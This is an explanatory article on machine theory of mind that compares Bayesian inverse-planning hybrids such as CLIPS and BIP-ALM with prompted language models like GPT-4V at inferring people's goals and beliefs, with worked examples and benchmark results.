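# Hybrid inverse-planning models and prompted language models compared on inferring goals and beliefs

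## Inverse planning, prompted language models and how the two are compared

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict their behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have it. Engineers now ask the same about machines because people rarely spell out everything they want, so a household robot or a software assistant has to infer some of it from what they do and say.

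Ana walks into a kitchen and opens a cupboard. To decide how to help, a helper has to guess what she wants, such as a mug or an apple, and where she thinks it is. If she wants a mug that is in the dishwasher, the helper should tell her so or fetch it. A helper that knew only what the cupboard holds would not know why she opened it.

*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), sorts methods for inferring goals and beliefs into prompting and model-based inference. A prompted model is a language model that is given the story or video and the question, and answers without any outside inference procedure. The main form of model-based inference is inverse planning, which infers a person's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would have led a roughly rational planner to act as the person did. Many recent systems are hybrids, which compute probabilities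 over goals or beliefs explicitly and use a language model, called the backbone, for some of the steps. Researchers have compared hybrids with prompted models since 2024, when the strongest prompted model in the comparisons was OpenAI's GPT-4V. By late 2026 it was GPT-5.4.

### From a step to a goal

Inverse planning needs four ingredients. There is a list of hypotheses, here the goals Ana might have. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before anyone has seen her move. A model of planning then gives the likelihood, the probability of the observed action if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the action has been taken into account:

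P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / (the same product summed over all goals)

Most of the work sits in the likelihood. A perfectly rational planner would always take the cheapest route, so a single odd step would rule a goal out for good. Real people dither and take detours. The usual remedy is a noisily rational planner, which favours cheap routes without insisting on them:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost left after the action) / (the same term summed over all available actions)

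The parameter β sets how rational the person is. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and as β grows, the planner comes closer to always picking the best action.

Suppose Ana stands five paces from the cupboard on her left, which holds the mug (goal A), and five paces from the fridge on her right, which holds the apple (goal B). Both goals have a prior of 0.5. She takes one pace to the left, which leaves her 4 paces from the mug and 6 from the apple. A pace to the right would have left her 6 from the mug and 4 from the apple. With β = 1, the likelihood of her step under A is exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 0.881, and under B it is 0.119. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for the mug is 0.881. If she takes a second pace to the left, the remaining distances for the two options again differ by 2, and the posterior rises to 0.881² / (0.881² + 0.119²) = 0.982.

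The prior and β both affect the result. If Ana has coffee every morning and the mug's prior probability is 0.8 instead of 0.5, one step raises it to 0.967. If β is 2, one step has the same effect as two steps at β = 1. If β is 0.5, the first step raises the mug's probability from 0.5 to only 0.731. Someone has to choose these numbers or fit them to data, and if β is too high, the system will be very confident on very little evidence.

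### When the person is wrong about the kitchen

So far Ana knows where everything is. Now suppose that somebody has moved the mug from the cupboard to the dishwasher, which is next to the fridge on the right, without her seeing it. She still walks left to the cupboard, even though it is empty.

An observer who assumes that Ana knows the true state of the kitchen cannot tell whether she wants the mug or the apple. Both are now on the right, so a step to the left has a likelihood of 0.119 under either goal, and the posterior for each goal stays at 0.5 however far she walks.

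The way out is to make each hypothesis a pair, one goal and one belief:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(belief) × P(goal)

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total turns the products into probabilities.) There are four pairs of goal and belief, since Ana may want the mug or the apple and may think the mug is in the cupboard or in the dishwasher. Each pair has a prior of 0.25. A step to the left is sensible only if Ana wants the mug and thinks it is in the cupboard, so its likelihood is 0.881 under that pair and 0.119 under each of the other three. The posterior for that pair is 0.711 after one step and 0.948 after two. The calculation infers Ana's belief along with her goal, and the helper, who knows the cupboard is empty, can tell that this belief is false. When Ana opens the cupboard and finds nothing, the model updates the belief it attributes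 to her and predicts that she will turn round.

Psychologists probe this ability with the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) takes as a case study the hypothesis that three-year-olds cannot represent false beliefs at all. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) moved the test into simulated apartments. A person is about to open a container that does not hold the object she is looking for, and the question is whether she thinks the object is inside. She probably does,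 since she is about to open it.

These calculations use three kinds of decision model. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the person sees the whole situation, and the model lists the possible states, the actions, what each action changes and the penalty for taking it. This fits Ana's situation before anyone moved the mug. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), she sees only part of the situation and acts on a belief, meaning a probability for each way the world might be. In an interactive POMDP, each agent also has beliefs about the other's beliefs and goals, so the model can represent Ana thinking that Ben thinks the mug is clean. Social goals also require a model with more than one agent. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) used inverse planning in MDPs with several agents to infer whether one agent was helping or hindering another. Each addition makes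 the model more realistic but requires more computation. Optimal planning in POMDPs is intractable in general, which is partly why the classic experiments stayed small.

### How well the calculation matches people

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out an early form of the framework in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) and tested it more fully with human judges, always under full observation, in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, past a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 animations, the average ratings correlated at r = 0.97 with a model in which the dot pursues one goal but may occasionally switch to another. The correlation was only 0.82 for a model with a single fixed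 goal, because that model could explain a detour only as noise.

People's ratings followed the logic of inverse planning. A dot heading for goal B would have taken the short cut through a gap in the wall. When the dot went round the wall instead, people rated B less likely well before it turned towards any goal.

But a crude heuristic, which takes the goal to be whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96 in the same experiment. On most trials the dot's heading reveals the goal, so any sensible method does well. The heuristic's large errors all came from trials where the latest steps fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier path distinguished them. When participants had to judge in hindsight what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point, the switching-goal model scored 0.95 and the heuristic 0.91. The difference was clear in a third experiment, where twenty-three people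 saw the dot's routes from some starting points and had to predict its route from a new one. To do this, they had to decide whether it had been stopping somewhere on purpose along the way. A planning model that allowed for such stops reached 0.96, and the heuristic, extended to handle the task, reached 0.54.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added beliefs to inverse planning by using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In their scene, now a standard example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, then turns back and eats Korean. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appears in the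 scene.

Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this type. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone searching for his favourite open food cart and had to infer where three hidden carts stood. To find out which parts of the model mattered, the researchers also tested versions with a part removed, and a rival model that used only motion cues. The numbers are cross-validated correlations with the average human judgment.

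| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model necessarily makes its predictions of belief ratings much worse, but it also worsens its predictions of desire ratings. Goals and beliefs explain the same steps, so an error about one causes errors about the other. The motion-cue model's results on beliefs make it look better than it is, because its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, and the researchers had to fit its weights separately for each experiment (10 weights in one and 48 in the other).

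This evidence is strong but narrow. The worlds were small grids, with 24 possible arrangements in the cart experiment. The researchers fitted β to the participants' answers and left out five of the original 78 scenarios because the behaviour made no sense for a rational agent. That exclusion is reasonable, but it means the test covers only behaviour the model can interpret. A good fit also does not show that people run Bayes' rule in their heads. Baker and colleagues present the model as an account of what people compute and leave open how they compute it.

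### Where a language model comes in

For a helper in a real kitchen, the bigger problem is that people have to build the model by hand. Somebody had to specify the trucks, the parking spots, the walls, the cost of a step and the list of things the student might want. Chandra and colleagues observe that every probabilistic model of this sort built so far covers a particular agent on a particular task. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a study of how machines recognise intentions, similarly argues that handwritten goal lists and world models cannot cover every instruction a person might give. Language models have learned about many kitchens from text, and hybrid systems use that knowledge in several places.

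One job of the language model in a hybrid is to translate text into symbols that the explicit part of the system can work on. In Jin and colleagues' hybrid, BIP-ALM, GPT-4 turns a description of an apartment into symbols such as In(apple, fridge), and the test question into two competing hypotheses about goal and belief.

Language models can also supply likelihoods. BIP-ALM gives a smaller language model the state, the goal and the belief, and uses the probability that model assigns to the action the person took, instead of solving a planning problem for every hypothesis. This is fast, but it changes what the likelihood means, because the estimate comes from what the language model has learned about how people behave, not from costs as in the formula with β. Jin and colleagues report that the estimates are sometimes wrong. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative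 Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLIPS, which infers goals from actions and ambiguous instructions together. Its language model scores how likely an instruction is under each candidate plan.

A language model can also propose the hypotheses. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o write 20 candidate accounts of a diner's food preferences, including that the diner picks at random or takes whatever is convenient. This saves researchers from writing the list themselves, but any goal missing from it has a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise.

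The most ambitious job for the language model is to write the inverse-planning model itself. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the language model selects the variables needed to answer a question. AutoToM starts with a minimal model of the latest moment and adds a goal, a belief or an earlier moment as long as the answer remains too uncertain. Chandra and colleagues approach this step differently, suggesting that a theory of mind is best seen as a small programming language, with words like "knows", "wants" and "thinks", that can be used to write a new model for each situation.

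The more steps a hybrid system hands to the language model, the less of it is inverse planning in the original sense. At the extreme, the language model does everything except keep the hypotheses separate and multiply and normalise the probabilities. The comparisons test, in large part, whether those remaining steps are worth having.

### What the experiments measure

Accuracy is the most common measure, and it is hard to interpret without the chance level. Jin and colleagues' questions have two options, so guessing gives 50%; people got 93%. A score well below chance is also informative. A system that scores 10% on false-belief questions is making the same mistake nearly every time rather than guessing, most likely by answering from where the object really is. An average over question types can hide this kind of error, so it helps to look at belief questions (what does she think is true?)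 and goal questions (what is she trying to achieve?) separately.

Correlation with human judgments measures how closely a system's degrees of confidence match people's across many scenes, not just whether it picks the right option. A correlation of r = 1 means that the two lie on a straight line. Zhang and colleagues, for example, turned the maze and food-truck animations into captions and correlated the confidence of several systems with the original ratings. Correlation ignores scale, so a system whose probabilities all fall between 0.4 and 0.6 can still score close to 1. Human judgments also show how people read each other, which may differ from the truth. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that people overrate how rationally others act.

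Speedup is how much sooner a person finishes a task with a helper than alone. It is the measure closest to what one would want from a helper, but also the messiest, because it depends on the helper's planning as well as its guess about the goal. A helper can also produce some speedup without inferring the goal. In the simulated household tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, a helper that picked the person's goal at random produced an average speedup of 6.3%, although it slowed the person down in half of the episodes.

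The computation each method uses can be measured in calls to the language model and in tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. AutoToM averages about 27 calls and 10,000 tokens per question. A prompted model needs only one call, but that call can be long and slow if the model is a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

### Four questions to ask of each comparison

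A performance gap between a hybrid system and a prompted model can have causes unrelated to inverse planning. To find most of them, a reader can check whether both had the same inputs and ran on the same backbone, what people supplied by hand, and how recent the prompted model was.

The methods being compared sometimes receive different inputs. In the video tests of Jin and colleagues, GPT-4V got a few frames sampled from each clip, while BIP-ALM had a perception module that processed every frame. Part of any difference in their scores may therefore come from perception rather than from inferring goals and beliefs. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by converting video and text into a single written description and giving it to every method.

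To control for the backbone, a comparison should run the same language model both inside the hybrid and on its own. Gelpí and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and gave both versions the same 20 hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o for AutoToM and for the competing prompting methods and hybrids, but the reasoning models they tested were necessarily different models. A win over a reasoning model is therefore harder to attribute to the method than a win over plain GPT-4o, because the backbone differs too.

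Human labour also affects the comparison. A researcher who tells a system which goals are possible, how much effort a step takes or who can see into which room has already answered part of the question. Training data can give a similar advantage. BIP-ALM's smaller language model could learn from 1,000 synthetic household videos, made by the same procedure as the test videos and labelled with the true goals and beliefs, while GPT-4 had no such training. This kind of preparation is legitimate, and a robot maker might gladly do the same for one kitchen, but the result then shows only how well the system works in that kitchen.

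The age of the prompted model matters because language models have changed quickly. A hybrid's lead over GPT-4V shows what explicit inference added to the models available at the time, but a newer model may match the hybrid without it. Researchers also can't always test stronger models. Zhang and colleagues left reasoning models out of their household-assistance test because these took more than a minute per step, so the speedup comparison is only with GPT-4o.

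## Following ambiguous instructions: CLIPS and GPT-4V

A person's requests are evidence about what they want, and so are their actions. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in one calculation in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023). They used a puzzle game called Doors, Keys and Gems, in which a human and a robot move around a grid with four gems of different colours. The human wants one of the gems, and some gems are behind coloured doors. A door opens only with a key of its own colour, and each key works once. The robot can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it cannot pick up gems. An outside observer watches both players, reads what the human said at the start, and tries to infer which gem the human wants.

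A full model of such a pair would have to represent what the human thinks the robot thinks, and so on. Ying and colleagues avoided this by treating the two players as a single agent with one goal and one joint plan. They admit this is odd, because players who both already know the plan don't need to say anything, but they accepted it to keep the calculation small.

For each gem, a planner finds the best joint plan, and a short program picks out the steps worth mentioning, such as handing over a key. GPT-3 Curie, a small early OpenAI model, receives those steps and seven examples of how such steps turn into requests. Its only task is to compute the probability of the words the human used, so it doesn't have to guess the gem.

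In one scene, the human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" She can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is nearer to the red door, so the request makes little sense if she wants either one. The posterior shifts immediately to the yellow and blue gems. People who saw the same scene without the instruction still thought the green gem was possible after twenty steps.

Across 20 scenes, the model's posteriors correlated with people's average judgments at r = 0.965 when both had the instruction and at r = 0.925 when neither did. But Ying and colleagues did not test a prompted language model, and their observer did not have to help anyone.

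### From observer to assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Ying, Mansinghka and Tenenbaum took both of those steps in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Their system, CLIPS, acts as the robot. After the person makes some moves and gives an instruction, CLIPS decides what to fetch or unlock.

CLIPS assumes that the person works out how she and the assistant could best reach her goal together, does her own part, and expects the assistant to do the rest. CLIPS is not given her goal, so it computes a joint policy for every goal on its list. Each policy assigns a probability to every move that either player could make next, and is noisily rational, like the planner that predicted Ana's steps. CLIPS considers 33 values between 1/8 and 32 for β, the parameter for how rational the person is. It estimates costs during the game by searching around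 the current position, so it does not have to solve the whole game in advance.

To connect a plan with a sentence, CLIPS runs the plan forward, keeps the steps a speaker might mention, and forms short commands from subsets of them. The subsets matter because people leave things out: someone who needs two red keys may ask for one. The language model then scores the sentence against every command, and CLIPS adds up the results:

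P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan), summed over all commands

The posterior combines this with the evidence from the person's moves:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(words | plan) × P(person's actions | plan)

The formula deliberately leaves out the assistant's own actions. If the assistant counted them as evidence, it might conclude from not having moved so far that the person wants something she doesn't need help with.

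Then the assistant has to act, often before it is sure of the goal. CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(goal, plan | actions, words) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two, doors 2 and 3. Door 2 gives the most efficient route to the blue gem, the more likely goal, but choosing it puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both. To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose the blue gem has a probability of 0.7 and the green gem 0.3. Reaching the blue gem takes 10 steps through door 2 and 12 through door 3, reaching the green gem takes 12 through door 3, and failing to reach a gem counts as 50 steps. The expected number of steps is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 for door 2 and 12 for door 3. CLIPS does open door 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues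 also tried a version that pursued one goal drawn at random from the posterior, and it opened door 2 about 66% of the time.

CLIPS cannot ask which door the person means, although people often ask when they are unsure what someone wants. Its formula also gives an action no extra value for revealing more about her goal.

### Three plates and a request for cutlery

In one of the household problems, a person puts three plates on the table and then says "Could you get the forks and knives?" She does not say how many. CLIPS starts with twelve possible goals: setting the table for one, two, three or four people, with plates alone, plates and cutlery, or plates, cutlery and bowls.

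Her request makes the four goals without cutlery very unlikely. The three plates she has put out make a table for one or two very unlikely, since nobody laying a table for two has a reason to put out a third. That leaves three or four places, with or without bowls. If she were expecting four people, a plate would still be missing, and she might have asked for it too. A request for cutlery alone therefore favours three places. Nothing so far settles whether she wants bowls, but the assistant doesn't need to know that yet, because three forks and three knives are right either way.

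Movements can also clarify an ambiguous request in the puzzle game. In one problem, the person asks for a yellow key while on her way to pick up a red one. Her route fits any of the three gems on the left of the map, so CLIPS cannot determine which one she wants, but it still picks the correct yellow key, the one on the left.

### GPT-4V against CLIPS

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for Doors, Keys and Gems, each with four possible goals and one instruction. They wrote another 25 for VirtualHome, a household simulator, where the person might be laying a table, preparing food or serving drinks. Each of these had 6 to 12 possible goals, and ten had more than one instruction. A hundred people judged the Doors, Keys and Gems problems, giving 50 answers per problem.

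The researchers tested GPT-4V only on the puzzle game. They gave it the person's instruction, the rules in effectively the same wording that human participants received, and a single image, the last frame of the animation those participants had watched. They asked it which gem the person most likely wanted and which keys or doors the robot should deal with, and gave it no worked examples.

Of the four other methods, two were cut-down versions of CLIPS, one using only the person's words and the other only her movements. The other two took the instruction literally, using a language model to work out which command it expressed and ignoring everything the person had done. Given "the red key", the naive literal assistant took any red key, and the efficient one took whichever was quickest to get.

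In the puzzle game results below, precision is the share of the keys and doors a method chose that were right, and recall is the share of the right keys and doors that it chose.

| Method | Probability on true gem | Precision | Recall | Plan length (CLIPS = 1) | Correlation with people, gem | Correlation with people, help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
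| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Random guessing would put 0.25 on the true gem. GPT-4V's 0.29 has a standard error of 0.08, so these results give no sign that it could infer the goal at all. CLIPS did better than the average participant, both at identifying the gem and at choosing how to help. (The conference version gave GPT-4V's recall as 0.26, which the researchers later corrected to 0.37.)

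In VirtualHome, CLIPS assigned a probability of 0.63 to the true goal, compared with 0.37 using words only and 0.25 using movements only. A literal assistant's plans were 1.48 times as long as CLIPS's plans.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that CLIPS is more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V. However, they did not measure plan length or the person's effort for GPT-4V. The model named keys and doors but never controlled the robot, so the evidence against it concerns only accuracy.

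### What CLIPS had and GPT-4V lacked

CLIPS was given an exact symbolic map, while GPT-4V had to read the same map from an image. GPT-4V read it badly, referring to labels that were not there and missing which gems lay behind which doors. When asked about "the red key", it inferred that the person wanted the red gem and sent the robot for key 1. Its written explanations were still coherent in reasoning that keys open doors of the same colour and doors lead to gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a strong language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the map, but they did not test this.

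CLIPS also processed each of the person's moves in order, while GPT-4V was given one still image and told that the person had taken several actions. CLIPS had a planner to work out which keys each gem requires, and GPT-4V had to do this without one. The list of goals gave CLIPS no advantage in the puzzle game, because GPT-4V's prompt named all four gems.

CLIPS also relied on a good deal of human work. The researchers decided which kinds of action people mention and wrote 18 examples of commands turned into requests. In the puzzle game, they set the cost of picking up a key at 5 for the human and 1 for the robot, and the cost of waiting at 0.6. For VirtualHome, they derived a formula by hand for the remaining cost, because the general search was too slow or too unstable.

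In the puzzle game, CLIPS used Curie, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that was years behind GPT-4V. The researchers preferred older models without instruction training because these give less extreme probabilities. CLIPS's success with such a weak model counts in favour of the hybrid design, because it shows how little CLIPS needs from the language model once it has a planner and a map.

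The measurements of helpfulness have another weakness. They used a simulated person who followed a joint plan as long as the assistant seemed to cooperate, which is nearly what CLIPS assumes about people. The literal assistants were also at a disadvantage because they stopped helping once they had carried out the command, so their plans were bound to be longer whenever the person had asked for only part of what she needed. The correlations with human judgments do not depend on the simulated person, so they are stronger evidence that CLIPS interprets these requests sensibly.

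The words-only and movements-only versions of CLIPS have the same goals, map, planner and Bayesian inference as the full model, and differ from it only in the evidence they use. Adding the person's movements to the words-only version raises the probability of the true gem from 0.55 to 0.74, and adding her words to the movements-only version raises it from 0.31 to 0.74. These versions are not controls for the comparison with GPT-4V, because they don't test what explicit inference adds to a language model. Testing that would require giving a language model the symbolic map and the list of moves and asking it for the goal.

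The words-only version of CLIPS reached 0.55 without using any of the person's moves, while GPT-4V, given the same sentence, reached 0.29. More than half of CLIPS's lead over GPT-4V therefore does not depend on combining words with movements. Much of that part probably comes from the map and the planner.

The movements-only version scored poorly partly because of timing. In the main test, every assistant stopped updating its beliefs once the person had spoken. When the researchers let the assistants keep watching while they helped, the movements-only version's precision in the puzzle game rose from 0.43 to 0.88. Its plans were then only 15% longer than those of CLIPS in the main test, and 3% longer in VirtualHome. So on these problems, much of an instruction's value is that it comes before the person's actions have revealed the goal.

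Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these problems with a later prompted model, and an exact repeat of the original is impossible because OpenAI withdrew Curie in January 2024. The closest work is *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), which introduces Tomcat, an assistant that runs on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemma-3-27B and responds to incomplete or indirect instructions in Doors, Keys and Gems. It sets a new task in the same game, so it does not update the CLIPS comparison. Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), describes CLIPS as far more reliable than language models on their own. That is true of late-2023 models given the map as a picture, but it is an open question whether it holds for a current model given the map as text.

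### Later systems that combine words and actions

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-based test, which removes the problem of interpreting a picture. The test, HandMeThat, is a set of household tasks in which a person does some chores and then asks a robot for something, such as "Could you pass that from the sofa?" If she has been putting books into a box, she probably means a book. Level 1 requests are unambiguous. At level 2 the robot has to work out what she means from what she has been doing, and at level 3 it also has to consider why she chose those words. Level 4 requests stay ambiguous even then, and the robot can only go by what people usually want.

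The researchers' method, FISER, has the model state what the person wants from the robot before it chooses any actions. They tested it with GPT-4 Turbo and with small neural networks of about 5 million parameters, trained from scratch on the task. Neither version uses Bayesian inference, so the results bear on whether an explicit step for the person's intention helps, not on inverse planning itself. The table gives success rates in per cent.

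| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt with task knowledge | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, intention first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Small trained network | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| Small trained network, intention first | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |

The two GPT-4 Turbo rows have the same backbone, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing CLIPS with GPT-4V. The extra step helped on every ambiguous level, but GPT-4 Turbo still failed on nearly two thirds of the level 2 requests. Misjudged intentions accounted for 31% of its failures at that level, and invalid or invented actions accounted for 36%.

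The trained networks have a large lead because they were trained on the benchmark's own tasks, with the correct intentions as labels. At level 4 they even outscored people, 43% to 30%. Since a level 4 scene doesn't contain enough information to determine what the request means, the most likely explanation is that the networks had learned what HandMeThat's simulated people tend to want.

CLIPS and HandMeThat both require goals to be defined in advance. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its cooking assistant, BALI, takes a stated preference such as "I want something sweet and healthy" and observes what the person does. A language model proposes dishes, scores their fit, and revises the list as the cooking goes on. BALI then looks a few moves ahead and picks an action that suits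 the plausible dishes. BALI is a looser hybrid than CLIPS because the language model's scores replace both the cost-based likelihoods and the Bayesian update from the person's actions.

BALI can also ask questions. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one dish has all the probability and log n when n dishes are equally likely. It asks when H exceeds log n multiplied by a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and falls with time, so the robot does not question the cook too often. BALI uses Bayes' rule to estimate which question would reduce the entropy most.

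Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated sessions with 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. The prompted baseline received the person's preferences, a brief context and the list of possible actions, and chose one action at a time. It caused 13.1 unnecessary steps per session with Phi-4-mini, a small model, and 11.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. BALI caused 4.9 without asking questions. When it asked questions, it caused 4.1 with Phi-4-mini and 3.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

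Despite the big advantage in these figures, BALI's best guess without questions was only slightly more accurate than the small prompted model's. It was the right dish 57.5% of the time, against 56.4%, though BALI had the right dish among its top three guesses more often, 98% against 87%. Its best guess improved substantially, to between 75% and 79%, only when it could ask questions, about two per session. The prompted baseline could not ask questions and did not look ahead. The experiment therefore supports planning ahead and asking questions more than it supports any particular way of inferring goals from actions.

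Knowing the possible recipes also made a large difference. With the list of 30, the small prompted model's unnecessary steps fell from 13.1 to 6.2, and BALI's, without questions, fell to 1.9. An older method that planned ahead but ignored language had 2.1. Nearly all this evidence comes from simulated cooks who never made a mistake or changed their minds. The only trials with a physical robot were three sessions with members of the research group. In those sessions, BALI took 12 to 14 seconds per step.

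The most recent of these experiments, *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), tested two versions of a robot with people. A person and the robot built a structure from nine pieces, and each knew only how it should look from their own side. In the first version, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model in the GPT-5.4 family, predicted what the person would do under each of four views she might have, and compared those predictions with what she had done. This gave a probability for each view, as in inverse planning, but without calculating costs. The second version used the same model for planning and conversation but did not estimate the person's view.

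Five graduate students worked with both versions and finished the structure every time. With the estimate, they needed 5.2 steps on average and rated their trust in the robot at 84.9. Without it, they needed 6.4 steps and rated their trust at 81.1. The comparison is well designed because both versions share a backbone, but with five people a difference of 1.2 steps could easily be chance. The robot updated its estimate only twice per session, and the estimate may have helped partly by giving the planner the four possible views.

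## Questions about household videos: BIP-ALM and LIMP

The comparison of CLIPS with GPT-4V used 30 puzzles. Larger comparisons use sets of multiple-choice questions about what someone in a simulated home wants or believes. Jin and colleagues published one such set, MMToM-QA, in January 2024, along with a hybrid model called BIP-ALM. Seven months later, *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set in which two people in a home may help, hinder or mislead each other, along with a hybrid model called LIMP.

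### What MMToM-QA asks

MMToM-QA has 134 videos of a person searching an apartment for everyday objects, averaging 36 actions each. Half of its 600 questions are about beliefs and half are about goals. Each question comes with a clip and a text that lists what the cupboards and tables hold and describes what the person does. Every question has two options, so guessing scores 50%.

In one belief question, Jennifer walks up to the cabinet in her living room and is about to open it. According to the text, it holds crisps, wine and several other things, but no cupcake. If Jennifer has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet? The right answer is yes, because otherwise she would have little reason to open it.

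In one goal question, Mary goes round her kitchen opening and closing cabinets. The last one holds a bag of crisps, and she closes it without taking anything. Has she been looking for crisps or a condiment bottle? The right answer is the condiment bottle.

Other belief questions are about a container that the person walked past without checking. Since she has not gone back to it, she probably thinks the object she wants is not there. Some goal questions include what the person believes. For example, if Mark walks to a cabinet even though he thinks there is no water glass inside, he probably wants something else.

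Jin and colleagues recruited 180 people to answer a sample of 120 questions. Their accuracy was 93% with both video and text, 82.5% with text alone and 68.9% with video alone.

### Where the right answers come from

The answer key comes from the simulation, not from human judges. Jin and colleagues had a planner control the person in VirtualHome, the household simulator. *NOPA* (2023), a study of household helpers that uses the same planner, describes it as hierarchical, meaning it breaks a task into smaller ones before choosing each step. The simulated person has a goal and assigns a probability to each place where an object might be. She sees everything in the room she is in except what is inside closed containers. Because she cannot see everything, her decision problem is a POMDP, like that of the student looking for a food truck.

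To determine the right answers, Jin and colleagues wrote an "ideal observer", a program that has a full record of what the person has seen and can run the same planner. It discards any belief that contradicts what she has seen, then runs the planner for each remaining pair of goal and belief and discards the pairs under which the planner would have acted differently from her. (The paper's appendix reverses this last rule, apparently by mistake.) Each question offers one hypothesis that the observer kept and one that it ruled out.

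The answer key therefore also comes from inverse planning, done with the true planner and perfect knowledge of what the person saw. A system that could repeat the calculation exactly would score 100%. The right answer may also differ from the goal that the simulator gave the person. Jennifer may never have wanted a cupcake, since the question is only what she would believe if she did.

People agreed with the answer key 93% of the time, which is good evidence that it makes sense. But the goal questions assume that someone who passes over an object in plain view probably does not want it, a convention that Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. A real person might see the crisps, shut the cabinet and come back for them later. People gave the expected answer to 83% of questions like Mary's, their lowest score on any type, and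 to only 65% when they had just the text.

### How BIP-ALM answers a question

BIP-ALM first turns the video and the text into symbols. It builds a three-dimensional map from each video frame and identifies which objects are inside or close to which others. GPT-4 extracts the same kind of facts from the text and turns the two answers into hypotheses. The system then merges the two sets of facts, using those from the text wherever they conflict.

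Next, the system reconstructs what the person believed at each moment. It assumes the person starts out thinking the goal object could be anywhere. When the person looks somewhere and does not find the object, the system rules out that place. The researchers wrote these rules by hand, so updating the belief does not use a language model.

The likelihoods come from a small language model, which receives the belief as a list of places where the person thinks the object might be. Jin and colleagues tried two such models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and LLaMA 2 with 7 billion. For hypotheses 1 and 2, BIP-ALM computes

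P(1 | actions) / P(2 | actions) = [P(belief 1 | earlier belief) / P(belief 2 | earlier belief)] × product over all steps of [P(action | 1) / P(action | 2)]

and picks hypothesis 1 if the result is above 1.

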